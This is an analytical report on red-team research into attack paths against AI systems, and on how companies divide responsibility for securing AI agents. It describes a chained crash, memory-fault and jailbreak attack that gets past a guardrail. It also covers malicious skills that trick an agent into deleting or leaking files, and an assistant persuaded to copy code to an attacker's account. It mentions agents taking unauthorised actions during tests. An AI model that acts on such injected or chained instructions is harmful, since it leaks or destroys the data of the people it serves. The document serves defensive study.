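The promptware cases show which steps are possible. Experiments can also measure how often an attack works and how much that rate changes when researchers alter one part of the attack or the system. Many of these experiments test a model by itself, which leaves out most of an attack path. A few researchers have attacked whole systems, as red teams do inside companies.

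### A crash, a memory fault and a jailbreak

Many AI products pass each request through several components. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) call these compound AI systems and argue that the extra components defeat many known attacks. A jailbreak that depends on an exact string of odd words may fail if another model rewords the request first. A guardrail, a model that checks requests for harmful content, may then block the reworded request. The researchers therefore chain together weaknesses in models, software and hardware. They collected 100 papers on attacks against models, 100 publicly recorded software flaws, and known hardware attacks. A language model picks attacks from this collection that suit the attacker's goal and access, tries them on the system, and revises the chain until it works or time runs out.

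In the main test, the attacker wants a harmful answer from a system with a query enhancer (which rewords requests), a guardrail and a generator (which writes the answer). The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker uses a software flaw to crash the query enhancer. The enhancer only improves the answers, so engineers often let requests bypass it when it is down.
2. The attacker causes a fault in the guardrail's memory, so that the guardrail misreads the request and approves it. The generator has its own copy of the request, which stays intact.
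3. The generator receives the request with a jailbreak string attached and answers it.

The attacker has no administrator rights and uses the ordinary interface, but knows how the components are arranged and can run programs on the same physical machine. Running programs there makes the memory fault possible. That access is plausible in a public cloud but much harder to get on machines that a company doesn't share.

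Banerjee and colleagues tried three kinds of memory fault. Changing the word that would trigger the guardrail worked for 82% of requests, and making the guardrail ignore that word worked for 72%. The most successful method, at 94%, gave enormous weight to a word chosen at random. Most words in a harmful request are harmless, and one of them can outweigh the rest if its weight is large enough. This method is also the most practical, because the attacker doesn't have to find the triggering word in memory.

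The reported success rate for the whole attack is between 57% and 77%, depending on the kind of fault, but this is a calculation. For the best kind of fault, one version of it is

0.973 (the fault occurs) × 0.94 (the guardrail approves) × 0.82 (the jailbreak works) ≈ 0.75

The first figure comes from an earlier paper on memory faults. ATAG's scores had the same weakness, but independence between the steps matters less here because all three rates are high, and the joint rate would have to lie between 0.73 and 0.82. It matters more whether the three rates still hold when the steps are combined into one attack. The calculation omits the first step, the crash, and so assumes that it always succeeds. In a real attack, the guardrail would also process the jailbreak string, which might change its output. The test therefore shows that each later step can work, but not how often the complete attack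 would succeed.

The attack would also leave traces with different teams, and neither trace would look much like an attack. The application team would see a crash in an optional component, while AI engineering would see a request that the guardrail had approved. One control is to refuse all requests while the query enhancer is down. An attacker who can crash the enhancer could then take the whole service offline, but the company may still prefer that.

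### An attack divided among several skills

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, assume an attacker with much less access. They study skills, reusable packages of instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a certain kind of task. People share skills in public repositories, where an attacker can also publish them. The attacker cannot reach the victim's computer or talk to the agent, but knows roughly what the user will ask for and which files and skills the agent will start with. The attacker can also rehearse on a copy. The experiment starts with the malicious skills already available to the agent, so it does not measure how often people would install them.

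Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some files and keep the originals. One skill has the agent record, correctly, that the summary is finished and, falsely, that one original is approved for deletion. Following a later skill's instructions, the agent acts on the record and deletes the file.

Dong and colleagues tested this method with four aims: sending a file outside, fetching and running an outside program, deleting a file, and writing false content into the user's results. The attacks succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%) on six models. Success rates for each combination of model and aim ranged from 54.8% to 90.3%. On two of the models, they also compared the chain with other versions of the attack, making 115 attempts with each.

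| Version of the attack | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of skills | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Same chain, but the record says the action is unauthorised | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| All the instructions merged into one skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
| Unwanted action stated openly in one skill | 3.5% | 3.5% |

These comparisons are better evidence that chaining matters than a collection of successful attacks would be, because the tasks, aims and models stay the same. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons don't isolate the cause. Merging the skills puts all the instructions in one place and also removes the written record, and either change could explain the drop. Lengthening a chain can also make an attack less successful. When the researchers added an empty fifth skill to the attack that writes false content, its success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 90.3% to 45.2%.

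A user would often not notice the attack. On GPT-5.4, the share of checks passed on the user's own task changed by only 2.6 percentage points on average, which suggests that checking the quality of an agent's results is a poor way to detect an attack. The average includes runs in which the attack failed, so some successful attacks may still have damaged the user's work.

Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can learn from such a record. Suppose the agent decides whether to delete the file using only the record and whatever else it has in view at that moment. Then

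rate of wrong approvals + rate of wrong refusals ≥ 1 − D

where D measures how differently the view tends to look when the user has allowed the deletion and when the user has forbidden it. D is 0 if the two cases look identical and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. The attack makes them look identical. An agent that deletes the file 80% of the time will then do so in 80% of the cases where the user forbade it, and will refuse in 20% of the cases where the user allowed it. Being more cautious only exchanges one error for the other. To do better, the agent needs information from outside the record, such as the user's original request.

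This suggests a defence, which Dong and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4. They told the agent to distrust any file written while it was following a skill, and to check such files against the user's request. The attack success rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%, but on 72 tasks with no attack, the share of checks passed also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%, which few companies would accept. They tested only attacks written without this defence in mind, so an attacker who adapted to it might do better. The defence also leaves the decision to the model, whereas a permission check outside the model, in front of the deletion tool, would not depend on the model's judgement of the record.

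The fifth attack in the study wastes money by having the agent finish one piece of work, record that fact and start another. Token use rose to between 2.2 and 36.4 times the normal amount, depending on the model. In the simplest version of Dong and colleagues' cost model, each round of work uses c tokens and the agent starts another round with probability q, so the expected total is c / (1 − q). The agent averages ten rounds if q is 0.9 and twenty if q is 0.95. An agent can also run up a large bill without an attacker. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour.

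### Giving the testing agent a graph

An analyst draws a graph like ATAG's before anyone attacks. Two studies from 2026 instead propose that an AI agent use a graph during a penetration test to track what it has found and choose its next step.

In *Thinking in Graphs*, the independent researcher Joas Antonio dos Santos argues that agents fail to chain their findings because they store them as one long text. He proposes storing them in a graph database, where a single query can find an attack path. In his example, an invented company network with five machines, the query returned a path from a finding rated medium to control of the network. The result took about 54 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the full set of findings. But dos Santos wrote the graph by hand and no agent attacked anything, so the example shows only that a database can find a path already recorded in it. He says the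 hard problem is getting an agent to record its findings correctly, and he labels the expected improvements as projections. The study has no baseline, so it cannot show that the graph helps.

His method of rating findings also needs care. It adds points to a finding's CVSS score if the finding leads to a valuable asset, and more points for each medium-risk or high-risk step on the way. Three medium findings became critical as a result. But because risky steps add points, one finding scores 11.3 by a path of five connections and 11.0 by a path of four, although an attacker would normally prefer the shorter path.

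Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, did run an agent. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, which makes the testing agent and the language model they used. In their method, a language model reads the agent's logs and draws an attack graph. A program then treats the graph as a game in which the attacker chooses a path and the defender chooses how often to inspect each point. For a given path,

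chance of catching the attacker = the sum, over all points, of (chance that the defender inspects the point) × (chance that the attacker is there)

The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. It turns the result into a short digest of advice on promising paths and weak points, which it adds to the agent's standing instructions. It updates the digest about every 80 tool calls.

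They tested the method on one practice system with a well-known software flaw, and gave the agent 40 minutes for each attempt.

| Guidance | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Digest assembled from a template | 3 of 15 | 20.0% |
| Digest written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise in success rate from 20.0% with one digest to 42.9% with the other. The improvement over no guidance is larger, from 13.3% to 42.9%, but it is based on eight successes in 29 attempts across both groups. If guidance made no difference, the guided agent would still show an advantage at least this large about 9% of the time by chance.

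It is also doubtful that the graph caused the improvement. With the template digest, which used the same kind of graph and the same calculation, the agent succeeded only once more than with no guidance. Nearly all the improvement appeared when a language model wrote the advice. A fair test of the graph would include a fourth group, in which a language model wrote advice from the logs without a graph. Until somebody runs that comparison, one can conclude only that regular written advice may help a testing agent and that a graph may be a useful source for it.

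In the same study, language models identified 70–90% of the points that human experts had marked in logs from five real exercises. The models usually took less than a minute, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes. A draft graph of this quality could save an analyst time, but the percentage doesn't measure whether the points were connected correctly, which also matters for an attack path. In one exercise, a model found the right points but left one of them out of the path.

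### Code copied to an approved site

Red teams working for companies attack systems in use, with all their old accounts and exceptions. The September edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws partly on such exercises. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, sells red-team exercises, so it has an interest in showing that they find serious problems. The report's examples are still useful because they come from working systems and involve controls that companies relied on.

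Help Net Security describes one exercise from the report. Testers targeted an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code and its automated build and release process. They persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it a credential for an account they controlled on GitHub, which was on the company's list of approved sites. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to the testers' account.

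This path is almost the same as the one through the support assistant, except that the attackers supplied the credential for the last step. Each team at such a company could reasonably have made an assumption that was true, or nearly true, of its own area.

| Team | Reasonable assumption | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Only employees and approved tools can read the code | An approved tool can pass the code on |
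| AI engineering | The assistant needs broad access to do its work, and only employees use it | Whoever persuades the assistant can use its access |
| Identity | The assistant's own account has no rights on outside accounts | The assistant can accept somebody else's credential |
| Network | Developers need GitHub, so the site has to be on the list | The approval covers every account on the site |
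| Detection | Copying code and sending it to GitHub is the assistant's normal work | The destination account was new |

The company could break this path by allowing traffic only to its own GitHub accounts, or by preventing the assistant from using any credential supplied in a conversation. Training the assistant to distrust stories about security tests might also help, but the testers could then try a different story. An outsider would still need access to an internal assistant, perhaps through an employee's stolen account.

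Other Mandiant exercises found the same kind of gap. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, describes AI systems in which an attacker could change the labels that mark data as sensitive. Filters that stop sensitive data from leaving rely on those labels, so an attacker who changes a label can get the data out without touching the filter. If one team maintains the labels and another runs the filter, neither will see a fault in its own work. Kutscher also says that in several exercises the testers got in by tricking a person, then used the company's own AI to carry out the rest of the attack, including stealing data.

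Detection tools can become part of an attack path. Google Cloud reports that Mandiant's testers hid malicious code in chat transcripts, and that a server that summarised or displayed those transcripts could be made to run the code and leak data. A detection team that collects transcripts from an AI agent should include its log viewer, and whatever access the viewer has, in the attack graph. Some companies may struggle even to start this mapping, since Mandiant often found no register of applications and no inventory of the software in AI systems, according to Google Cloud.

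The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) concludes that the most pressing problems are often basic weaknesses and rarely new AI-specific attacks, such as model theft. The exercises fit this view, although a red team looking for the easiest way in will tend to find basic weaknesses first.

### Whether AI needs its own red teams

If basic weaknesses matter so much, a company might ask its existing red team to test its AI systems. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) support this in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which calls AI red teaming a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI, so a team that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating an attacker.

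A review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming shows how far apart the two fields are. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting ordinary software. The review covers only published research, and professional testers may well attack both AI components and ordinary software, as Mandiant's do. Still, the figures suggest that someone trained in only one field would miss part of a path like the one through the support assistant.

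Sinha and colleagues fairly present the opposing view that AI systems differ in kind from other software. Its supporters want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. This view has some merit, because software flaws can usually be repaired, whereas Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many weaknesses in models have no known fix. Some AI harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a user's mental health, also involve no intruder, and penetration testers have no special skill in judging them. Sinha and colleagues advise bringing in psychologists and other experts for this work.

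For attack paths, though, the case for a combined team is strong, partly because of the rules of engagement, the agreement on what testers may touch. If the rules for testing the support assistant cover only the chatbot, the testers must stop when it calls the database. They will report at most that the assistant followed a stranger's instructions, and won't find out that its account can read every customer's record.

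Sinha and colleagues say that AI models must be tested together with the systems around them, and criticise researchers who pursue small gains in attack success rate while ignoring easier routes to the same result. Dong and colleagues' experiment supports them. GPT-5.4 complied in 3.5% of attempts when asked openly to take the unwanted action, but the chain succeeded in 84.3% with the same model and tasks. A company that ran only the first test might conclude that the model was safe to use with outside skills.

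Tests of a model alone are still worth doing. Testers can easily repeat them thousands of times and run them again whenever the model changes, whereas on a working system they may get only a few attempts before being asked to stop. A model test can give the success rate for one connection on an attack graph, but it cannot show what lies beyond that connection.

### Exercises with the defenders in the room

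A red team often works without warning the defenders, to test whether they notice. In a joint exercise, often called purple teaming, the two groups work through an attack path together. After each step they check whether a control blocked it, any system recorded it, an alert followed, and somebody responded correctly. If a control blocks a step, the testers can note this, switch the control off and carry on, to find out whether detection would work if the control failed.

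An exercise on the support assistant might produce the following results, which are invented.

| Step | Blocked? | Recorded? | Alert? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows instructions in a ticket | No | Yes, in the prompt log | No | None |
| The assistant queries the whole customer table | No | Yes, but without the ticket number | Yes | An analyst closes the alert as a routine export |
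| The assistant sends the records to the file-sharing site | No | The destination only | No | None |

The table shows that an alert came, but the analyst couldn't recognise the query as suspicious because the database log had no ticket number. The company would gain more from adding that number to the log than from buying another alert. A report from an unannounced exercise might record only that customer data left the company and nobody stopped it. A joint exercise also measures the durations and alert probabilities that a joined graph needs. It measures response speed less well, because analysts who know an attack is coming will respond faster than usual.

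Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the related question of whether attackers and defenders do better when they share what they know. In their matches, two teams of AI agents, rather than people, competed on practice systems described as "very easy". Each team had one attacker and one defender. They varied which members of one team received a guidance digest, and that team played against an unguided one. The table shows wins and losses, and the remaining matches were ties.

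| Who received guidance | First system, won–lost | Second system, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3%–42.9% | 19%–23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1%–28.6% | 25%–15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9%–23.5% | 13.6%–31.8% |
| Both, with one shared graph | 38.1%–33.3% | 52.4%–28.6% |

A team with a shared graph also played against a team with separate graphs, and won 55% to 15% on the first system and 42.9% to 14.3% on the second. This is the study's best evidence for combining what attackers and defenders know. However, the agents with a shared graph also shared everything else they had seen, so the benefit may not come from the graph. Against an unguided team on the first system, sharing gave almost no advantage, and guiding only the defender worked better. The number of matches is also small. The paper reports 25 per pairing, but the percentages correspond to totals between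 17 and 22. With 21 matches, a result of 38.1% to 33.3% is eight wins to seven. Sharing looks promising for AI agents on easy problems, but the results provide little evidence about human teams in a company.

### What a successful or failed test proves

A successful test proves that a path existed in the tested version for someone with the testers' access. That is usually enough to justify a repair, and the testers can repeat the attack to check that the repair works. The test does not show how likely a real attack is. To follow these paths in practice, an outsider would first have to get a program onto the right machine, get a user to install several malicious skills, or reach an assistant meant for employees.

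A failed test proves much less. Suppose a red team submits 20 malicious tickets to the support assistant and none of them works. If each ticket has the same independent chance of success, the highest success rate that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

An attacker with that success rate would need about seven tickets on average. To lower the limit to 1%, the team would have to submit about 300 tickets without a success.

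Even this limit applies only to the kind of attack the team tried. Dong and colleagues tried to make GPT-5.4 write false content, and failed on all 31 tasks both when they stated the aim openly and when they merged the instructions into one skill. By the same formula, a tester could have put the success rate of either attack below about 9%, but the chain of skills succeeded on 28 of the 31 tasks. A report of a failed test is therefore useful only if it states which attacks the testers tried, how often, with what access and on which version of the model.

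## Who is responsible for which part of the path

A red team that reports the path through the support assistant has found one problem with three possible repairs. AI engineering could make the model harder to mislead, the identity team could narrow the service account, and the network team could tighten the outbound rule. Each team can reasonably expect one of the others to act. Several organisations have published advice on how to divide such work, but the evidence about how companies actually divide it is much weaker.

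### What the guidance assigns

The most detailed advice is in *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. The paper describes five groups: leaders, engineers, operations and monitoring staff, compliance staff, and testers such as red teams. It recommends that companies adapt accounts and permissions to AI agents, for example by creating special privilege levels. However, none of the five groups is an identity team, so a company could adopt the whole scheme and still not know who should narrow the service account's permissions.

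CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is more precise, using a RACI matrix to mark who carries out a task (responsible), has final authority over it (accountable), gives advice (consulted) or only hears about it (informed). CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) applies the same terms to suppliers and customers, and says each component should have exactly one accountable party. In this table, the first three assignments come from the responsibility framework and the last two from the incident framework.

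| Task | CoSAI's assignment |
|---|---|
| Map the system | The organisation lists its AI systems; the application developer documents how each one works |
| Set permissions | The organisation decides which data an agent may reach; the application developer builds the limits |
| Keep records | The application developer and the supplier of the agent platform collect them; the organisation decides how long to keep them |
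| Judge alerts | An AI engineer declares an incident, under the authority of an incident commander |
| Stop an agent | An AI engineer takes the model offline on the commander's authority, after consulting lawyers |

CoSAI's matrix has columns for the incident commander, who runs the response, and for AI engineers, lawyers and communications staff, but none for detection analysts or for the identity and network teams. This would be awkward for the support assistant. The first alert comes from the database log and goes to the detection team, but the person meant to declare an incident works in AI engineering and may never see that log. CoSAI calls the matrix an example to adapt, and a company could start by adding the missing columns.

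Microsoft's page on threat modelling covers mapping, tool permissions and records of prompts, tools and outputs. It also recommends that a person confirm high-risk actions. It addresses its advice to "organizations" and doesn't specify which team should do any of it, or who may stop an agent. One useful test it gives for the records is whether the company learns of misuse from them or mainly from users' complaints.

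NIST arranges its advice by outcome. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) uses the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). CoSAI's incident framework applies the same functions to AI, and puts the inventory of systems under Identify, permissions and prompt logs under Protect, monitoring under Detect, and containment under Respond. These functions do not correspond to individual teams. For the support assistant, Protect alone would involve AI engineering, identity and network staff. The profile is a preliminary draft from December 2025. According to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST held three working sessions in April and May 2026 and staff are still reviewing comments. NIST has since replaced "artificial intelligence" with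 "super intelligence" in the project's name.

According to CyberMaterial, earlier guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that before an agent starts work, a company should establish who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who has the authority to shut it down. Mapping attack paths is not on this list, though the owner would be the obvious person to do it.

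The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (running an agent in a confined environment). CIR Magazine's *NCSC* adds that companies should be able to shut an agent down quickly in an emergency. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

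### The division of work inside one company

CoSAI's responsibility framework describes an attack much like the one on the support assistant, in which a prompt injection makes a customer chatbot expose personal data. The model's developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting it. The platform supplier is responsible for isolating its customers' systems from one another, and the application developer for checking inputs and limiting data access. The organisation that deploys the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and having a response plan.

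The work divides further inside that organisation, as the next table shows for the support assistant. The last column proposes who decides when two tasks conflict, because a RACI matrix only shows who decides each task.

| Function | What it sees | Steps it can block | What it must pass on | Who decides a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design and the planned data flows | Any step, by changing the design before launch | The current map, after every change | The assistant's owner, on design; the security chief, if the risk affects other systems |
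| Application | Tickets and database queries | The query, by returning only the ticket's own customer | The ticket number, for the database log | The owner of the customer data |
| AI engineering | Prompts, outputs and tool calls | The model following a ticket, unreliably; tool calls, with a check outside the model | Test results for each model version, and what each tool exposes | The assistant's owner, on removing a tool |
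| Identity | Accounts, permissions and logins | The query, by narrowing the account | What the account can really reach | The owner of the customer data |
| Network | Destinations and volumes | The transfer, by narrowing the outbound rule | New approved sites, and who can open accounts there | The security chief |
| Detection | The records it receives | None, unless it may suspend the assistant | Alerts with the ticket number, and gaps in the records | The incident commander, on whether an alert is an incident |
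| Incident response | Alerts and surviving records | Any step still to come, by suspending the assistant | What happened, to every owner and to the lawyers | The incident commander |
| Red team | Whatever the agreed scope allows | None | The path, the version tested and the number of attempts | Whoever authorised the test |

Any two of the eight functions could disagree, which makes 28 pairs, so nobody will write a rule for every dispute. Many disputes will probably be about one team doing the work for a control that protects something another team owns. If narrowing the service account takes five days of engineering, the identity team may prefer that the network team spend two days on the outbound rule. The owner of the customer data is a suitable judge, because that person would be responsible for a loss and can compare what each repair achieves. The assistant's product manager is less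 suitable, because broad access makes the product more useful and the manager therefore has a reason to keep it.

CoSAI's incident framework gives product managers a similar power. It makes them accountable for the severity, impact and priority levels in response playbooks (prepared instructions for handling incidents), while the detection team does the work. Product managers know what an outage would cost, but they also have a reason to give a low rating to an incident that would take their product offline. An incident commander should be able to raise the rating.

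Stopping an attack can also conflict with investigating it. Under the incident framework, responders make forensic copies before containing an attack, and containing an attack on a model with memory includes resetting that memory. An AI engineer may want to wipe the memory at once, while an investigator wants to copy it first. If the attack takes four minutes, the commander has no time to hear both sides. Disabling the assistant's tools solves the immediate problem because it stops the query and the transfer but leaves the memory intact for the investigator.

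Whoever has the authority to stop an agent must be able to use it in time. CoSAI's responsibility framework gives an example scale of five interventions, from automatic guidance to an emergency shutdown by the security chief or another executive. At the fourth level, the incident commander orders an immediate halt within seconds of a safety violation. That leaves no time to phone the commander and explain the situation, so the commander would have to approve a rule in advance, such as "suspend the assistant if one ticket leads to queries about more than ten customers", and let a program apply it. A company should also check that the halt works. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI recommends testing the shutdown mechanism every month or after each deployment.

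### Buying a service, building on a model or training one

The support assistant's owner might have bought it as a finished service, built it on a supplier's model, or trained and run the model itself. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant, too, wants controls to vary along these lines. CoSAI's responsibility framework divides the cases by what the supplier operates: a finished application, a platform for building applications, or only the computers. The customer's duties grow in that order. Applied to the five tasks, they would be roughly these:

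| Task | Buys a finished service | Builds on a supplier's model | Trains and runs its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the system | Its own data, users and connections to the service | Also the application, its tools and its accounts | Also the training data and the software that runs the model |
| Set permissions | Which data the service may reach, within the settings offered | Every tool and account the application uses | Also who may change or copy the model |
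| Keep records | Whatever the supplier makes available | Prompts, outputs and tool calls | Also how the model was trained and changed |
| Judge alerts | Alerts from its own systems, and the supplier's notices | Alerts from the application as well | Alerts from every layer above the hardware |
| Stop an agent | Cut the service's access to company data, then call the supplier | Switch off the application | Take the model itself offline |

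A company that buys an AI service still decides which data the service may reach, which is one of the most effective controls, but it can't see much of the attack path. If the supplier doesn't disclose tool calls, the company will see a query and an outbound transfer but not the ticket that caused them, so it should ask for tool-call records before signing the contract. CoSAI's 2025 advice to defenders adds that a supplier's ordinary support desk won't recognise "model producing inconsistent outputs" as a security incident. The company therefore needs a security contact at the supplier and agreed criteria for when to use it.

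A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on its own machines takes on most of the duties in the last column. However, as Help Net Security points out, it may have little information about the model's training data and code. The company can test how the model behaves, but it can't fully investigate a weakness that entered during training.

The responsibility framework isn't always consistent with its own rule about one accountable party. In its summary matrix, every cell in the supplier's rows is marked "provider-managed", even where the customer's cell assigns the customer full accountability. The detailed tables in the appendix are clearer. For example, they assign computing, storage and networking to a supplier of bare computing infrastructure, and the model's guardrails and monitoring to the customer.

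Another of its tables assigns accountability for each kind of text that reaches a model. The customer is accountable for users' input whether it uses a finished service, a platform or bare infrastructure. For the documents a model retrieves, the application developer is accountable in a finished service and the customer on bare infrastructure, but on a platform accountability is "shared". If the company has built its assistant on a platform, the table therefore doesn't specify who should check the company's wiki for instructions that an outsider plants there and later triggers with an innocent question. The company is the better choice, since it controls who can write there and the supplier probably never sees the pages.

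CoSAI also shifts responsibility according to how independently an agent acts, on a scale from 0 to 5. At levels 0 and 1, where a person starts every action, the user's organisation is mainly accountable. At levels 2 and 3, where a person approves plans or supervises, the application developer becomes accountable. At levels 4 and 5, where people handle only exceptions or review the results afterwards, the developer shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform. This sharing is another departure from the rule of a single accountable party.

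The support assistant doesn't fit one level. If an employee must approve each draft reply, drafting is at level 2, but the assistant queries the database and sends files without approval. A company that classified the assistant by its most visible task would make its controls too weak. It would be better to rate each tool separately and base the assistant's monitoring and shutdown tests on the highest rating.

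Even with the duties divided, the framework leaves the question of who pays for a failure to law and contracts. It mentions a Canadian court that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 for refusing to honour what its chatbot said about its bereavement policy. A company can ask a supplier to reimburse it, but its customers will probably still hold the company responsible.

### What companies are known to do

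A percentage from a survey of ownership is hard to interpret unless readers know who was surveyed, when, who paid for the survey and how the questions were worded. *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, a TechRadar opinion article by the marketing chief of the security company Mimecast, says that 98% of organisations have unapproved AI tools in use, but gives no sample, date or question. It also cites Mimecast's own records of about 8,000 pastes and uploads to unapproved tools every hour, without saying how many companies or employees the records cover. Even if both figures were based on a sound method, they would measure the use of unapproved tools, not who is responsible for securing approved ones.

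CoSAI says that responses to AI incidents stall because each party blames another. One of its examples, in *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, is a car dealership where customers manipulated the chatbot into agreeing to sell a new car for one dollar. CoSAI attributes this to nobody having defined who set the limits on what the chatbot could promise. The diagnosis is fair, but one case can't show how many companies have the same gap. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) says that hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it, which may have improved its advice but does not make it a survey of their companies.

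The wording of the question would matter a great deal. If a survey asked security chiefs, "Does your organisation have someone responsible for AI security?", a chief could honestly answer yes even if the identity team and AI engineering each believed the other was responsible for the assistant's account. A better survey would choose one working agent in each company and ask several teams separately, "Who may approve a change to this agent's access?" and "Who may switch it off tonight?" The share of companies in which all the teams gave the same name would measure ownership better than the chiefs' answers.

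### Whether agents need a category of their own

The TechRadar article argues that companies should treat agents as a faster version of insider risk, the danger from people who already have legitimate access, rather than as a new category of risk. This is because an agent runs with an employee's access or through a service account that somebody created. Companies can therefore use many of their existing controls. They can review an agent's permissions as they would an employee's, withdraw them when the agent's creator leaves, and check for changes in its usual behaviour.

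The support assistant is some evidence for this view, because two of the three weaknesses on its path are familiar ones that the identity and network teams can already repair. A company that set up a special group for agents might delay those repairs while the group was getting established.

But the assistant differs from an insider in who directs its actions. When an employee misuses an account, investigators can normally identify that person from the log. An assistant following a ticket is directed by an outsider who isn't in the identity system, so investigators need to know which text led to the action as well as which account carried it out.

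The article concedes that existing tools don't transfer well to AI agents. Software that prevents data leaks is designed for people moving files at human speed. Access controls limit what an agent can reach but don't show what it does there. The Cloud Security Alliance also says that traditional detection and response tools struggle against AI agents, but it means agents that attack a company from outside. It recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with set limits.

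Watching for unusual behaviour has a further weakness when the attacker is patient. In InfoQ's panel discussion, Vijay Dilwale describes an agent that helps to approve invoices. An attacker gradually influences the records it consults, until the agent skips reviews and approves payments it should refuse. If the monitoring program keeps updating its baseline of normal behaviour, that baseline may come to include the attacker's pattern. Dilwale's example is hypothetical, but this is a known drawback of any baseline that adjusts itself.

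Existing monitoring sometimes works. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July 2026, and an investigation traced them to the AI agents under test. A network team can see transfers whatever caused them, but by then data has already begun to leave. In UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models* (2026), the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, says that relying on detection after the fact will not be enough.

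On balance, agents need new records more than a new kind of permission. CoSAI's responsibility framework lists what to record: the agent's identity and session, each tool call and its details, messages between agents, human interventions and attempts to cross a boundary. The incident framework adds a session or trace number that links records from different systems. If the support assistant attached such a number to the ticket, the prompt, the query and the transfer, an analyst could follow the whole path without knowing in advance which team held which log. The incident framework also calls for saving the model's exact output, because the same prompt may produce a different output when an investigator reruns it.

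These records contain customers' words and data, so keeping them is itself a risk. An attacker may plant an instruction weeks before using it, which is a reason to keep the records for a long time, but privacy rules may favour deleting them early. CoSAI gives governance staff the decision about how long to keep them. They should consult the detection team, which knows how far back its investigations usually have to go.

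### A central team, existing teams or a named owner

A company can create a central AI security team. Few people understand both security and language models, and a central team lets them work on every agent the company runs. It can also test each new model version once for everyone. However, it doesn't control the service account or the outbound rule, so it has to persuade the teams that do. If those teams decide that AI is the central team's job, the company will have added one more boundary to the path. CoSAI warns that security becomes "an ivory tower exercise" without input from operations staff.

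CoSAI's responsibility framework suggests a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of its five layers, from business use down to the model supplier. The committee can set budgets and standing rules, and could approve the automatic suspension rule in advance, but it can't handle a live incident. The framework's layers also don't match the teams in most companies, so the lead for applications would still have to bring in the identity team to narrow an account's permissions.

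A second arrangement adds AI duties to existing teams. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, takes this approach and presents its system for AI incidents as an extension of existing incident response. The practical advantage is that the people who control an account or a network rule are also responsible for securing it. They already have on-call rotas and know whom to phone at night.

Existing teams may misjudge an incident that has no intruder. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advises that strong cyber response is an important foundation but that relying on it too much may backfire. If the support assistant sends a customer's records to the wrong person because of a model error, a response team might spend hours looking for an attacker while the company's legal deadline for telling the customer approaches. NIST proposes one project to update response practices for attacks on AI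 and a separate one on misuse and malfunction. In the first hour, though, a company may not know which kind of incident it has.

Adding duties also does not solve the central problem of attack paths. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component would not have prevented the attack on the support assistant, because each of the three minor findings had an accountable team but nobody was accountable for their combination.

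A named owner for each path would fill this gap. The owner would make sure that at least one reliable control broke the path and stayed in place, but would not have to operate every control. This would be difficult because even a modest application can have a thousand paths, and they change whenever somebody adds a tool or a permission.

Naming an owner for each valuable asset, such as the customer table, is more practical. All the paths that threaten the table end there, so one person can look for the control that would break the most paths. The NCSC's idea of an owner for each agent is also useful, because that person knows why the agent needs its access. The two owners will sometimes disagree. If the assistant's owner wants access to every customer's record and the table's owner refuses, the refusal should stand unless the security chief overrules it, because granting access later is easier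 than undoing a theft.

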